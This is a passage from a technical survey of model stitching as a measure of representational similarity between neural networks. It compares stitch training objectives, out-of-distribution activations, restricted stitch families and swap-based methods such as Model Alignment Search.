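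For a stitch, the predictors are the receiver's later layers, either alone or preceded by a stitch from the family $\mathcal{S}$. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the activations of the sender and receiver, and $Y$ the correct answer. With cross-entropy as the loss,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H_B \to Y \mid H_A) = \max\Big(0,\ \min_{S\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L\big(B_{>j}\circ S\circ A_{\le i}\big) - \mathcal L(B)\Big).$$

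The left side is the usable information about the answer that the receiver's activations add when the sender's are already available. The right side is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. The equation follows almost directly from the choice of predictors, so it mainly clarifies what stitching measures rather than adding new evidence. It shows that the penalty concerns information about the answer $Y$, not about the input. When colour and digit always match, either one determines the answer, so the colour and shape networks can be perfectly similar by this measure.

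Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Stitched networks often kept over 95% of the receiver's accuracy even when one layer's activations explained little of the variance in the other's. When the activations matched nearly perfectly, the stitch was almost always good.

How similar two layers look also depends on the task. When the same CIFAR-100 networks were scored on 20 broad categories instead of 100 narrow ones, their layers almost always looked more similar. A stitch that succeeds on a task with finer distinctions is therefore better evidence of similarity. At the extreme, the task is to reconstruct the whole input, and two representations that are equally good for that must contain the same information.

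### Whether ordinary stitches do the same

A defender of stitching can object that several of these experiments trained the stitch on a task the receiver had never learned. A stitch that must sort colours through a digit classifier can lower the loss only by assigning colours to digits. A stitch between two networks trained on the same task might instead match features that both networks have, and these experiments don't rule that out.

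The objection is fair. The colour-patch, birdsong and noise experiments show that a stitch can succeed without shared features, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, task-loss matching does not reward a stitch for matching features, so training can produce one that relies on class clusters if that is an easier way to get the right answers.

The objection doesn't apply to the colour and shape experiment, because both networks could already solve the task, or to the stitch from ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet, because the two datasets share the same classes. But information about shape may have passed through the stitch in both cases. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which shape was easier than texture to read from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network, even though such networks tend to classify by texture.

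Athanasiadis and colleagues provide a stronger example. They added a coloured pixel to each CIFAR-10 photograph, whose colour depended on the class, and trained a network on these images. The network did only slightly better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it relied almost entirely on the pixels. They then stitched it into a network trained on ordinary photographs, using images with the pixels added. At deep layers, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the receiver's. Leaks are a less likely explanation at those depths, since Hermann and Lampinen found irrelevant features harder to read in later layers.

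*NinaXander* (2026), which describes a way to join frozen language models from different families, offers another reply. It points out that Smith and colleagues trained their classifier stitches on the task loss, whereas direct matching might have exposed the differences. But Athanasiadis and colleagues found high agreement at deep layers with direct matching too. This would be expected if the receiver's activations for all cat photographs lie close together, because a stitch that detects the cat pixel could then approximate any of them by producing their average.

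They also found that stitches used pixel patterns that neither network had seen in training. A stitch can therefore learn to use a cue that appears only in its own training data.

A simple restriction on the stitch did not help either. Smith and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the stitch's weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Under a mild penalty, the colour network still stitched into the shape network with at least 99.9% accuracy at every position. Under a penalty ten times stronger, some stitches failed, but this did not separate different networks from identical ones, since the colour network stitched better into the shape network than into itself at four of six positions.

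### Failed stitches

Some pairs did not stitch, and Smith and colleagues argue that these failures are ambiguous too. With the Stylized network as sender and the ImageNet network as receiver, the stitched network reached at most 49.2% accuracy, against a baseline of 76.1%. They attribute this mainly to the Stylized network's own low accuracy of 56.2% on stylized images. At the last layer, a stitched network can do no better than a linear readout of the sender, so that stitch was almost bound to fail, whatever the two networks had in common.

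Whether the two networks count as compatible also depends on the baseline. The 76.1% baseline is the ImageNet network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on the stylized images used for the stitch was 7.2%, and by that baseline the two networks were compatible at every position.

A stitch may also fail because training did not find a good map, even though one exists. Smith and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 stitches for only 20 epochs, without tuning, and suggest that the noise might have stitched into earlier layers with more training. In VGG19, they retrained a poor noise stitch from several random starts, and its accuracy varied from 40% to 80%. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise treat the performance of a trained stitch as only a lower bound on what is possible.

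This problem seems to be worst at early layers. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, a better starting point for the stitch raised accuracy by 27 percentage points at layer 2 but only 3 at layer 22.

The format of a stitch can cause a large loss even when the two networks are identical. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) describes stitches between networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. As a control, each network was also stitched to itself, and it kept between 29% and 99% of its performance, depending on the depth. The stitch passes on a single summary vector, while the receiver's layers normally work on a sequence of vectors.

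### From classifiers to language models of different sizes

Smith and colleagues stitched only pairs of networks with identical architectures and equal widths, and the noise had the same dimensions as the activations it replaced. Nearly all the networks were image or audio classifiers. These results therefore do not directly show how a stitch between a small language model and a large one would behave.

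The only experiment that didn't involve classification used small autoencoders, networks that compress an image to 128 values and then reconstruct it. Smith and colleagues stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits, and judged by eye that the output images were recognisable digits. A stitch could pass this test by mapping clothing images to any region where the decoder produces digits, so the test shows little about how much information the stitch preserved.

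For language models, the cluster explanation is most worrying on narrow tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". When Smith and colleagues stitched just two noise clusters into the ImageNet classifier, accuracy reached 100% within one epoch. Predicting every token in ordinary text requires much finer distinctions. Almudévar and Ortega's argument implies that success on this task is better evidence, but they did not test language models or any other transformers.

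When linear maps between language models work, they may mostly carry information about the output. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that linear transfer between models succeeded only at the last one or two layers, and concludes that such transfer is not evidence of shared reasoning. This result resembles the late-layer successes in image classifiers, but the same explanation cannot account for the stitches that Chen and colleagues made around the middle of the Pythia and GPT-2 models.

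A language model can also fail to use activations that seem to match its own. *NinaXander* cites a preprint by Zhang and Xin, who fitted a linear map between small Pythia models. The map explained 88% of the variance after normalisation, but performance on multi-step reasoning tasks fell when they replaced the receiver's activations with the mapped ones, even after rescaling these to the receiver's usual size.

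## Whether the receiver is given activations it would produce itself

A receiver can succeed on activations that it would never produce, such as clustered noise, and a language model can fail on activations close to its own. Competing interpretations of a successful stitch differ first on how much this matters. If similarity means that one network can take over from another mid-computation, the stitch should give the receiver roughly what its own early layers would have produced. If it means only that the receiver can use the sender's information, the activations need not resemble the receiver's own.

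### Late layers stitch into early ones

Researchers found the problem when they stitched layers at different depths. Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, but Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every combination. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, one for each way of giving four stages either one or two blocks of layers. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, they used the task loss to train a stitch from each block of the sender into each block of the receiver.

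They expected each sender layer to stitch well into one or two receiver layers at about the same depth. Instead, accuracy was high, often near 90%, whenever the sender layer lay proportionally at least as deep as the receiver layer. If the sender has $I$ layers and the receiver $J$, the condition is

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

Even the last layers of one network stitched well into the first layers of another. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions.

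The stitched network runs a fraction $i/I$ of the sender and a fraction $1 - j/J$ of the receiver, and these add up to at least 1 exactly when the condition holds. The successful stitches were therefore those that skipped no stage of processing. In the failed ones, the stitch would have had to replace missing layers, which such a simple map can rarely do. This explains the failures, but not why a receiver's early layers, trained on simple features such as edges, work on activations from the end of another network.

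Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that late layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or may keep only the class, in which case the stitch has to pass on only the class. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch may find activations quite unlike the receiver's own that still lead to the right answers. The way they joined grids of different sizes makes the hacking hypothesis plausible. To get from the last stage to the first, they copied each value across an 8×8 block, so the receiver got a blocky pattern that a photograph would hardly ever produce.

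To test whether the task-trained stitches were hacking the receiver, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of stitches with direct matching. If there was hacking, the task-trained stitches' outputs should have been many orders of magnitude further from the receiver's own activations than the second set's outputs. On average they were further away in all four reported sets of results, but the squared error was less than three times as large in three of them and about a thousand times as large in the fourth. The researchers drew no firm conclusion.

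This test could hardly have settled whether the receiver was given activations it would produce itself, because distance does not measure how unusual an activation is. The receiver may produce activations that are far apart for two photographs of a cat. But even a small shift gives an activation the receiver would not produce if the shift is in a direction along which its real activations never vary.

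### Detecting unnatural activations

Balogh and Jelasity replaced the distance with trained detectors. They began with two sanity checks on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same position in another network of the same architecture. The table gives the percentage of cases where each measure picked the expected layer.

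| Measure | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Same position, ResNet-18 | Same position, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, error | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 8.33 | 12.5 | 8.33 |

Task-loss matching picked the layer itself for 51 of 80 layers in the eight-block ResNets and 29 of 120 layers in the twelve-block transformers. Some of these failures may be small, since many stitched networks were about as accurate as the intact one and another layer could win by a fraction of a percentage point. But when so many layers nearly tie, the score cannot be used to tell which of them are alike.

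Direct matching's perfect record on the same check is unsurprising, because when a stitch joins a layer to itself, least squares finds the identity map, with no error. In the harder comparison between networks, the accuracy of directly matched stitches was barely better than guessing for transformers. However, layer position may be a poor standard for transformers, because neighbouring layers share a residual stream and can be very similar.

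To find out what task-loss matching was doing, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each receiver layer. A detector is a classifier that takes the layer's activations as its input in place of an image. From its class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for an activation $h$, one computes an energy,

$$E(h) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(h)},$$

which is low when at least one class score is high. They first trained the detector to classify real activations. They then trained it further to give energies below −25 to activations from CIFAR-like images and above −7 to activations from unrelated images. Finally, they applied it to stitched activations, which it had not seen in training. They scored it by the probability that a random stitched activation has a higher energy than a random real one. A score of 0.5 means that the detector cannot tell them apart, and a score of 1 means that it separates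 them completely.

After task-loss matching, many pairs of layers scored close to 1, although most of the stitched networks were accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Every stitch started from the least-squares solution, so a stitch from a layer to itself started as the identity map, which matches the activations perfectly. In some of these cases, training still led the stitch to produce out-of-distribution activations, because the task loss does not penalize losing that match.

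The mosaic effect cannot be the only cause. Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout, and stitches between distant layers still performed well while producing out-of-distribution activations. Task-loss matching also produced out-of-distribution activations in the transformers, where every layer has the same number of tokens and a width of 192.

With direct matching, the detector could not distinguish the activations of accurate stitched networks from real ones, and accuracy was low when the activations were out of distribution. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching as a measure of similarity. They accept that a failed task-loss match can still be evidence that two layers differ, since such a permissive method should succeed if any match exists.

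Direct matching yields two scores, the error left by the fit and the accuracy of the stitched network. Balogh and Jelasity checked both against the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the activations. In one test, they removed dimensions from a layer and measured how well each score tracked the change in the classifier's accuracy. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.92 for stitched accuracy, 0.81 for the error and 0.72 for CKA. In another test, they compared layers at all depths across separately trained networks. For ResNets on ImageNet, stitched accuracy had a correlation of 0.96, while the error had no significant correlation. Stitched accuracy better indicates whether the activations are equally useful, while the error is better for locating a layer's counterpart.

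### When an unnatural activation matters

A detector can show that stitched activations differ from real ones, but the later layers may ignore the difference. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied this problem for interventions in general, such as replacing part of an activation to see how the output changes. They did not study stitching, but their distinction applies to it. A departure $v$ from a natural activation $h$ is harmless to claims about the output if

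$$B_{>j}(h + v) = B_{>j}(h)$$

for every activation in question. It may still be harmful to claims about the layers in between, because these could process the altered activation differently and arrive at the same output.

Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural activations. In their example, a small network outputs "class A" when any of three hidden units is active. Natural class-A activations use only the first two units. When they shifted a class-B activation by the average difference between the classes, the output changed to A as intended, but only through the third unit. Someone looking only at the output would think the shift had used the network's normal mechanism.

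In an extended version of the example, the answer also depended on a second, contextual input. The altered activation gave A in some contexts, but in others it gave an unrelated class C, which a natural activation would not have given there. A stitch could likewise pass on its test data and fail on other inputs, so it is worth testing it on text or images unlike those used to train it.

Task-loss matching is vulnerable to this problem because it rewards a right answer regardless of which units produce it. To find out whether a mechanism in the receiver runs on the sender's activations, a researcher therefore has to examine the mechanism itself, such as by checking whether the same attention heads are active on the same inputs. A detector can't replace this check because it can also miss a false match. In the earlier addition example, the receiver naturally produces the stitched activation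 (7, 0), but only for the inputs 7 and 0, not for 3 and 4.

Some unnatural activations are also avoidable. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the natural range to a method for finding the directions that encode a chosen variable in a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small penalty, the altered activations became more natural and the method stayed as accurate. The same might hold for many task-trained stitches, though Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures from that range do not rule out hidden pathways.

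### Errors that grow after the stitch

When Mai and colleagues stitched two large vision models, SigLIP2 and DINOv2, by direct matching, the distance to the receiver's activations was tiny at the stitch, around 0.001, but much larger at the receiver's last layer, especially for stitches at early positions. This contradicts the assumption behind direct matching that a small error at the stitch has small effects. Some of the growth could reflect a difference in scale between layers, but the theoretical bound given earlier also allows for it.

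They then trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final features (its activations just before the classifier). For stitches at early positions, this greatly reduced the distance at the last layer, while the distance at the stitch stayed about as low as before. Two stitches can therefore have errors of similar size at the stitch but affect the last layer very differently, because the effect also depends on the direction of the error.

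The next table shows the percentage of satellite images classified correctly when DINOv2 was the sender and SigLIP2 was the receiver. Each model has 24 layers. In the first two rows, Mai and colleagues trained the stitch without labels and then fitted a linear classifier to the result. SigLIP2 alone, with the same kind of classifier, reached 53.5%.

| Training of the stitch | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
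|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 49.4 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| Final-feature matching | 51.4 | 53.1 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Task loss from a random start | 25.1 | 39.4 | 62.3 | 68.6 |
| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Final-feature matching, then task loss | 51.7 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Direct matching did reasonably well, scoring about 4 to 5 points below the intact receiver at these positions, but final-feature matching did better at each of them. Accuracies far above 53.5% in the lower rows are weak evidence of similarity, because the stitch also learned to adapt the frozen models to satellite images.

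Task-loss training failed badly at layer 2. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the many frozen layers between the stitch and the error signal, which make it hard to improve a stitch that starts from random weights. But the starting point cannot be the only problem, because accuracy with a directly matched stitch fell from 49.4% to 33.1% after the stitch was trained on the task. The stitch may have overfitted, since there were only 14,260 training images.

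This weakens the one use that Balogh and Jelasity still accepted for task-loss matching, which is as evidence that two layers differ. Their experiments reduced the problem by starting from the least-squares solution, but at layer 2 even that did not help enough.

The recovery in accuracy at layer 2 also depended on the form of the stitch. For the results in the table, Mai and colleagues used a two-layer network as the stitch. With a linear stitch and the same two-stage training, accuracy at layer 2 was only 26.1%, although a linear stitch in the opposite direction, from SigLIP2 into DINOv2, reached 50.3%. So for the pair in the table, the better objective worked at this depth only with a more powerful stitch, which makes the capacity confound worse.

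Final-feature matching does not seem to need images from the task. Mai and colleagues trained stitches at layer 22 on 1.1 million general images and tested them on satellite photographs and pictures of moths and butterflies. These stitches did about as well as stitches trained on each task's own images, and in one case 2 points better. A stitch that works on tasks absent from its training data is less likely to depend on a cue specific to one task.

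### Matching all the later layers

A middle course is to match the receiver at the stitch and at every layer after it. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose an objective of this kind. Write $B_{j\to l}$ for the receiver's layers after $j$ up to and including $l$, and let $m$ be its output layer. Functional latent alignment looks for

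$$\min_{S}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \sum_{l=j}^{m-1} C_l\, \frac{\big\lVert B_{j\to l}\big(S(A_{\le i}(x_k))\big) - B_{\le l}(x_k)\big\rVert}{\lVert B_{\le l}(x_k)\rVert},$$

where the weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the receiver's own activations puts all layers on the same scale. If all the weight is on layer $j$, where $B_{j\to j}$ changes nothing, the objective is direct matching apart from this scaling. If it is all on layer $m-1$, the objective is essentially final-feature matching. The output layer is left out so that the stitch cannot exploit quirks in how the receiver finally separates the classes.

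Athanasiadis and colleagues' clearest evidence against task-loss matching comes from adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. They stitched together two ordinary classifiers with no resistance to such images and trained the stitch on adversarial examples. Training with the task loss gave the stitched network some resistance but reduced its accuracy on ordinary images. This resistance must have come from the stitch, since neither classifier had any. With direct matching or functional latent alignment, stitched networks were resistant only if at least one of the original networks was.

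They also trained stitches on images from only some of the ten classes and tested them on all ten. Stitches trained on the correct labels overfitted most. Functional latent alignment did best when the two networks had learned different tasks. When both had learned the same task, it had a clear advantage only for stitches trained on a single class. Otherwise, it did about as well as direct matching or imitating the receiver's output probabilities.

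With the new objective, late layers still stitched well into early ones, as Hernandez and colleagues had found, and stitched even better as Athanasiadis and colleagues added terms for later layers. Since the objective uses no labels, they conclude that this pattern reflects how the networks process information and is not an artefact of training on the task.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also suspect that Balogh and Jelasity underrated directly matched stitches by fitting them to only 100 images. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, which has a 4×4 grid, 100 images give 1,600 activation vectors to estimate 513 coefficients for each output channel. Direct matching became more accurate when they used the full training set, so some of the low scores for distant layers may have come from a poor fit.

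The pattern may not support the conclusion that Athanasiadis and colleagues draw from it. If the receiver shows neural collapse, matching its activations just before the output is almost the same as matching its predicted class, even without labels. A stitch from a late layer could then satisfy most of the later terms by passing on only the class, which is the explanation they wanted to exclude. This objection is weaker for language models, which do not fully collapse.

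### Choosing an objective for networks of unequal width

Task-loss matching is too lenient, while direct matching penalizes differences that have no effect on the receiver and can give too little weight to small errors that later layers amplify. Final-feature matching corrects both faults of direct matching but doesn't constrain the activations in the layers between. Functional latent alignment does constrain them, so it may rule out a stitch because of differences that would have disappeared by the output.

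Training the same stitch in several ways is therefore informative. If the stitched network works after direct matching, the receiver is probably computing on something close to its usual activations. If only final-feature matching works, later layers ignore or correct the remaining differences at the stitch. If only training on the task loss works, the success may not depend on any match between the networks.

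Most of this evidence comes from networks of equal size. The ResNet experiments include stitches between layers of unequal width, but the number of channels rises with depth, from 64 in the first stage to 512 in the last. Every stitch from a late stage to an early one therefore also goes from a wide layer to a narrow one, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Balogh and Jelasity found out-of-distribution activations in transformers of equal width, so a difference in width is not necessary to produce them. The models that Mai and colleagues stitched were also all the same size.

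An affine stitch from a narrower sender always produces somewhat unnatural activations, because it cannot vary its output along every direction of the receiver's wider activation space. If the receiver's real activations vary along the missing directions, a good enough detector could distinguish them from the stitched ones, even if those directions have no effect on the later layers.

Chen and colleagues provide the main results on language models of unequal width. They used only direct matching, so hacking through the task loss cannot explain their successes. But they trained no stitches on next-token prediction or on final features, so we cannot tell how much of their stitching penalty comes from the objective and how much from the models. Their choice of layers also matters, because in two of the three pairs the small model's layer is proportionally deeper than the large model's (halfway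 through GPT-2 small, for example, but 10 layers into the 24 of GPT-2 medium). When the small model is the sender, these pairs stitch a proportionally deeper layer into a shallower one, which Hernandez and colleagues found easy.

*BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) later used a mixed objective between language models of different sizes. For speed, a large model reads the prompt and a smaller one writes the answer. The stitch translates the large model's stored keys and values, the vectors that attention looks up at later tokens. One part of the loss keeps the translated vectors close to those the small model would have stored, and the other makes the small model's predictions follow the large model's. In all 30 combinations of model pair and dataset, the stitched pair beat a fine-tuned small model with the same number of trainable parameters. To do so, the stitch had to make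 the small model predict differently from usual, so this is evidence that the small model can use the large one's information, and not that the two would have stored the same thing.

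## Whether a more restricted stitch removes the confound

Changing the training objective does not reduce the stitch's capacity. Another response to the capacity confound is to restrict the allowed maps so that a stitch can undo only the differences between networks that should not matter. Those differences depend on where in the network one stitches, and they are harder to identify when the widths differ.

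### From matching neurons to training a network

The most restricted stitch in use is a permutation, which sends each of the sender's values to one position in the receiver. It can only undo a difference in how the networks number their neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) builds a similarity measure on this idea. The method renumbers one network's neurons to bring its activations as close as possible to the other's, and the score is the remaining distance. An orthogonal stitch can also rotate and reflect the activations, which leaves all distances between them unchanged. Less restricted stitches can stretch the space, bend it or drop directions.

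| Family | Differences that do not count against a match | Form when the widths differ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Order of the neurons | Partial matching, where some neurons share a partner or have none |
| Orthogonal | Also rotations and reflections | Matrix that embeds the narrow space in the wide one without changing distances |
| Invertible linear | Also the scale of directions and the angles between them | Matrix whose rank equals the smaller width, invertible only on the narrow side |
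| General affine | Also constant shifts, and anything in directions the stitch drops | Matrix whose rank is at most the smaller width, plus a constant |
| Small neural network | Any re-encoding that the stitch can learn | No special form |

Permutations need the most adjustment. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes soft matching, which replaces the permutation with a table of non-negative weights. Each of the table's $d_A$ rows adds up to $1/d_A$, and each of its $d_B$ columns adds up to $1/d_B$. If the sender has two neurons and the receiver has three, each sender neuron's weights add up to 1/2 and each receiver neuron's weights add up to 1/3. The first sender neuron might have a weight of 1/3 to one receiver neuron and 1/6 to another, whose remaining 1/6 comes from the second sender neuron.

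For an orthogonal stitch from a narrow sender, the condition becomes $PP^\top = I$, and any two activations $h$ and $h'$ satisfy

$$\lVert hP - h'P\rVert = \lVert h - h'\rVert .$$

From a wide sender to a narrow receiver, the closest equivalent preserves distances only within the directions it keeps.

A distance-preserving stitch from Pythia-70m into Pythia-160m still has about two-thirds of the degrees of freedom of an unrestricted one. The matrix has 393,216 entries, and the condition $PP^\top = I$ imposes 131,328 constraints on them.

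In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) offer a principled way to choose a family of stitches, based on which changes to a transformer's weights leave its outputs exactly the same. In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately), reordering the neurons is the only such change if the model uses the common GELU activation function. The residual stream allows any rotation if the model uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its values. Attention heads allow any invertible matrix. A permutation stitch is therefore too restrictive for the residual stream, where it could make a transformer look very different from a rotated copy that computes the same function. A rectangular version of the orthogonal matrix can also turn a narrow transformer into a wider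 one without changing its outputs.

Theus and colleagues used these changes to align independently trained vision transformers, and independently trained GPT-2 models. They could then blend the weights of two aligned models with little or no rise in loss. In one respect this is a harder test than stitching, because a single rotation must align the residual stream at every layer, whereas researchers usually train a new stitch for each layer. The result is good evidence that separately trained transformers can match under fairly restricted maps.

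### Sparse, low-rank and orthogonal stitches

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues compared families of stitches on convolutional networks of equal width. With direct matching, the best orthogonal stitch did as well as the best linear one at later layers. Because earlier work had shown that permutations were not enough, they also tried sparse stitches, a milder restriction in which most entries of $P$ are zero. They penalised the absolute size of the entries during training, then set the smallest ones to zero. With direct matching, accuracy dropped sharply once about 80–90% of the entries were zero, but task-loss matching still produced a usable stitch.

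In a layer with 64 channels, a stitch with 90% zeros has about 410 nonzero entries, or six or seven per channel, while a permutation has one per channel. If direct matching needs at least six or seven per channel, a channel in one network corresponds to a small group of channels in the other. The better results with the task loss are harder to interpret, because task-loss matching may find correspondences that squared error misses, or sorting images into ten classes may require few connections.

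Csiszárik and colleagues also limited the rank of the stitch to 4, 8 or 16. Task-loss matching again did better than direct matching at the same rank. But a low rank does not rule out the trivial way of stitching classifiers described earlier, because nine dimensions are enough to place ten class centres anywhere.

An orthogonal stitch does not rule out the confound at late layers either. Under neural collapse, the class centres form the same shape in both networks, so a rotation and a change of scale can map one set onto the other, however the classes are paired. Orthogonal stitches would then do as well as linear ones at late layers even if the two networks had sorted the images by different features. Csiszárik and colleagues did find that the two kinds of stitch perform equally well there.

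A comparison by Wu and colleagues gives more support to restricted families of maps. They grouped 35 ImageNet-trained image models by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each similarity measure, they calculated the gap between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity between groups, relative to the spread of the similarities. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which like CKA compares tables of how similarly each network represents different inputs, scored 3.95. CKA scored 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while an unrestricted linear map separated the groups less well.

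However, this supports tight measures only if models from different groups represent images differently. Someone who believes all good networks share their representations could reply that the tight measures are sensitive to superficial differences.

### What an unrestricted map can do

The case against very loose maps is much clearer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method related to stitching that compares a network with an algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and trains an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms a layer's activation so that each variable has its own coordinates. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, replaces one variable's coordinates in the first run with those from the second, maps the result back and finishes the run. The score is how often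 the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The network solves the task.
- One could list all its possible inputs in a sequence, as one can with texts.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
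- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.

The proof works because a layer's activation identifies the input. The map can therefore compute any variable of the algorithm, put its value in one coordinate and keep all the other information in the spare one. After a swap, the inverse map can compute the algorithm's new answer and choose an activation that makes the network produce it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data.

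In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, however, learning often succeeded. One task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence about one person giving something to another. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Using a neural network as the map, they got near-perfect scores on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On a simpler task with yes-or-no answers, the most complex maps scored over 80% on a small untrained network.

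Linear maps were more reliable. They came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance during training. But their scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Testing on new names also helped, because the learned maps failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences.

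Lenc and Vedaldi had already raised the same problem for stitches from layers that lose no information about the input. The theorem shows that swap tests, although they look more demanding, do not avoid this problem when the map is unrestricted.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but think that some matches still explain more than others. They argue that a good explanation helps predict what a system will do on new inputs, and that this should guide the choice of maps. One argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily use any information a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues also know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear map, although small recurrent networks provide examples. They expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.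 Using affine stitches therefore assumes that networks store information in a form that affine maps can capture, which the evidence so far makes reasonable for language models.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines swap tests with a tight map to compare two networks. The method works as follows:

1. Freeze both networks and give each a trainable rotation of its own activation space, with one overall scale factor. Call these $Q_A$ and $Q_B$.
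2. Choose a number $k$ no larger than the smaller width. The first $k$ rotated coordinates of each network form the shared subspace.
3. Run one network on a source input and the other on a target input. Replace the target's shared coordinates with the source's, rotate back and let the target network continue. For a swap from A into B, the new activation is
$$h_B' = \big[(h_A Q_A)_{1:k},\ (h_B Q_B)_{k+1:d_B}\big]\,Q_B^{-1}.$$
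4. Compare the output with the counterfactual behaviour, which is what the target network should do if the swapped information had been different and everything else the same.
5. Train both rotations together on swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between two runs of the same network. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in whichever direction does worst.

In Grant's main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and a trigger, and must then produce one response per object. If the target network has read three objects and the source network seven, the target network should continue after the swap as if it had read seven.

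An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it only has to find one activation that produces each behaviour. Model Alignment Search swaps only the shared coordinates. The unshared ones keep their values from the target input, and the swapped ones must produce the right behaviour whatever those values are. The swaps within each network also make the rotations less likely to use information that has no effect on behaviour.

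Grant compared the two methods on pairs of recurrent networks that had learned the same counting task from different random weights. A stitch of rank 2 was nearly perfect, while Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. The stitch could therefore succeed while passing on less information than the networks normally use. But these networks probably do count in similar ways, so the comparison doesn't show that Model Alignment Search would reject a false match that stitching accepts.

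A comparison between recurrent networks and transformers comes closer. CKA and RSA rated their hidden states as more similar than Grant thinks they are, while Model Alignment Search gave a low score. According to earlier work that Grant cites, the transformers recount the objects at every step instead of carrying a count forward. But Grant reports no stitch for this pair. The low score may also come from the transformer alone, because if it recounts from earlier tokens, a swap between two of its own runs could fail too.

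Other networks learned to respond with the count's remainder after division by 4, or with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Swapping the number variable worked within each kind of network but less well between kinds, and Grant concludes that networks represent numbers differently depending on the task. This makes sense for the remainder task, because a network that needs only the remainder could represent five objects the same way as one, and a counting network could not then recover the original number from that network's activations.

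Another experiment used networks that do chains of additions and subtractions. These networks must track both a running total and the number of operations left. The count in a counting network matched the number of operations left better than it matched the running total. Limiting the totals to the same range of numbers narrowed the gap but did not close it. Two networks can therefore match in one variable and differ in another, which a single stitching penalty would not reveal.

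Grant's method allows for unequal widths by padding the swapped coordinates with zeros or truncating them, but Grant did not test it on networks of different widths. In the number tasks, the activations Grant compared all had 128 values. In another experiment, the language models were all fine-tuned copies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. We do not yet know how well the method works between a small network and a large one.

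### The addition example again

In the earlier addition example, the stitch $c \mapsto (c, 0)$ had a penalty of zero although the sender had already added the two numbers. Allowing only a more restricted family of stitches does not reveal this. The stitch preserves distances, since two sums that differ by 5 map to points 5 apart. It is also a partial matching of neurons, because it copies the sender's one value to one of the receiver's two. No working stitch could be sparser or have a lower rank.

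Direct matching with a distance-preserving stitch does fail here, but because of scale rather than because the sender lacks separate addends. The best such map is $c \mapsto (c/\sqrt2,\ c/\sqrt2)$, from which the receiver computes a sum about 1.41 times too large. If the stitch can also change scale, the best map is $(c/2,\ c/2)$, and the receiver computes the right sum again.

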